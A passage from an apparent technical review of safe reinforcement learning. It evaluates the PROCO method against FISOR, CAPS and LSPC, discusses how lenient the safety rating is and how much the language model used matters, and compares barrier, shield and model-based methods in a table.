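| FISOR | 10.70 → 0.60 | 0 → 15 | 0.50 → 0.14 |
| CAPS | 4.96 → 0.69 | 1 → 12 | 0.38 → 0.11 |
| LSPC | 6.99 → 1.44 | 2 → 8 | 0.38 → 0.19 |

All three methods greatly reduce both cost and reward. With FISOR and PROCO together, the reward was 0.03 or less on six of the 17 tasks, on a scale where 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest returns in the data. On those tasks, the agent seems to have stayed safe partly by achieving very little.

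The safety rating also allowed some violations. The researchers scaled costs by 10 and rated an agent safe if its scaled cost was at most 1. If they divided by 10, an agent could violate the constraint on ten steps per episode and still be rated safe. The combination with FISOR had a reported cost of zero on only two tasks.

Other tests suggest that the model contributes to safety. When Xue and colleagues left out the simulated trajectories and used only the stricter labels, safety was much worse. Longer simulations made little difference in tasks where the model was accurate, but reduced safety in navigation tasks, where it was less accurate. Using GPT o4-mini or Gemini 2.5 Pro as the language model gave similar results, while DeepSeek R1 led to more violations. When the training data included all the available violations, PROCO still improved safety but lowered reward, so a designer with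 plenty of recorded failures has less reason to use it.

### Comparing the methods

The two rows for finite tables assume generative access and a truthful damage signal.

| Method | Needed beforehand | Violations during training | Samples | Memory | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier update | Damage signal | At most one per directly damaging pair | At most (L + 1)(\|S\|\|A\|/ρ) log(\|S\|\|A\| + 1) on average | One bit per pair | Never flags a safe pair; finds every unsafe pair in finite time |
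| Stored outcomes with backward search or replay | Damage signal | At most one per directly damaging pair | (\|S\|\|A\|/ρ) log(\|S\|\|A\|/(ρδ)) with probability 1 − δ | Up to 1/ρ outcomes per pair | Same as above |
| Shield from a known abstraction | Every possible outcome and a safety specification | None, if the threshold is zero and the abstraction is valid | None for the shield | The abstraction and the permitted actions | Certain, if the abstraction is valid |
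| Control barrier function | System dynamics and a valid function | None, if both are correct | None for the function | A formula and a model | Certain, if model errors stay within the margin |
| *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* | Rough model, bound on its error and a known safe policy | Possible, but expected cost stays within the limit | A finite number of episodes | All observations and M sampled functions | High probability, for expected cost only |
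| PROCO | Recorded data and a written constraint | None, because training uses only recorded data | Whatever is in the data | The data, simulated failures and several networks | Depends on model error; none for zero violations after training |
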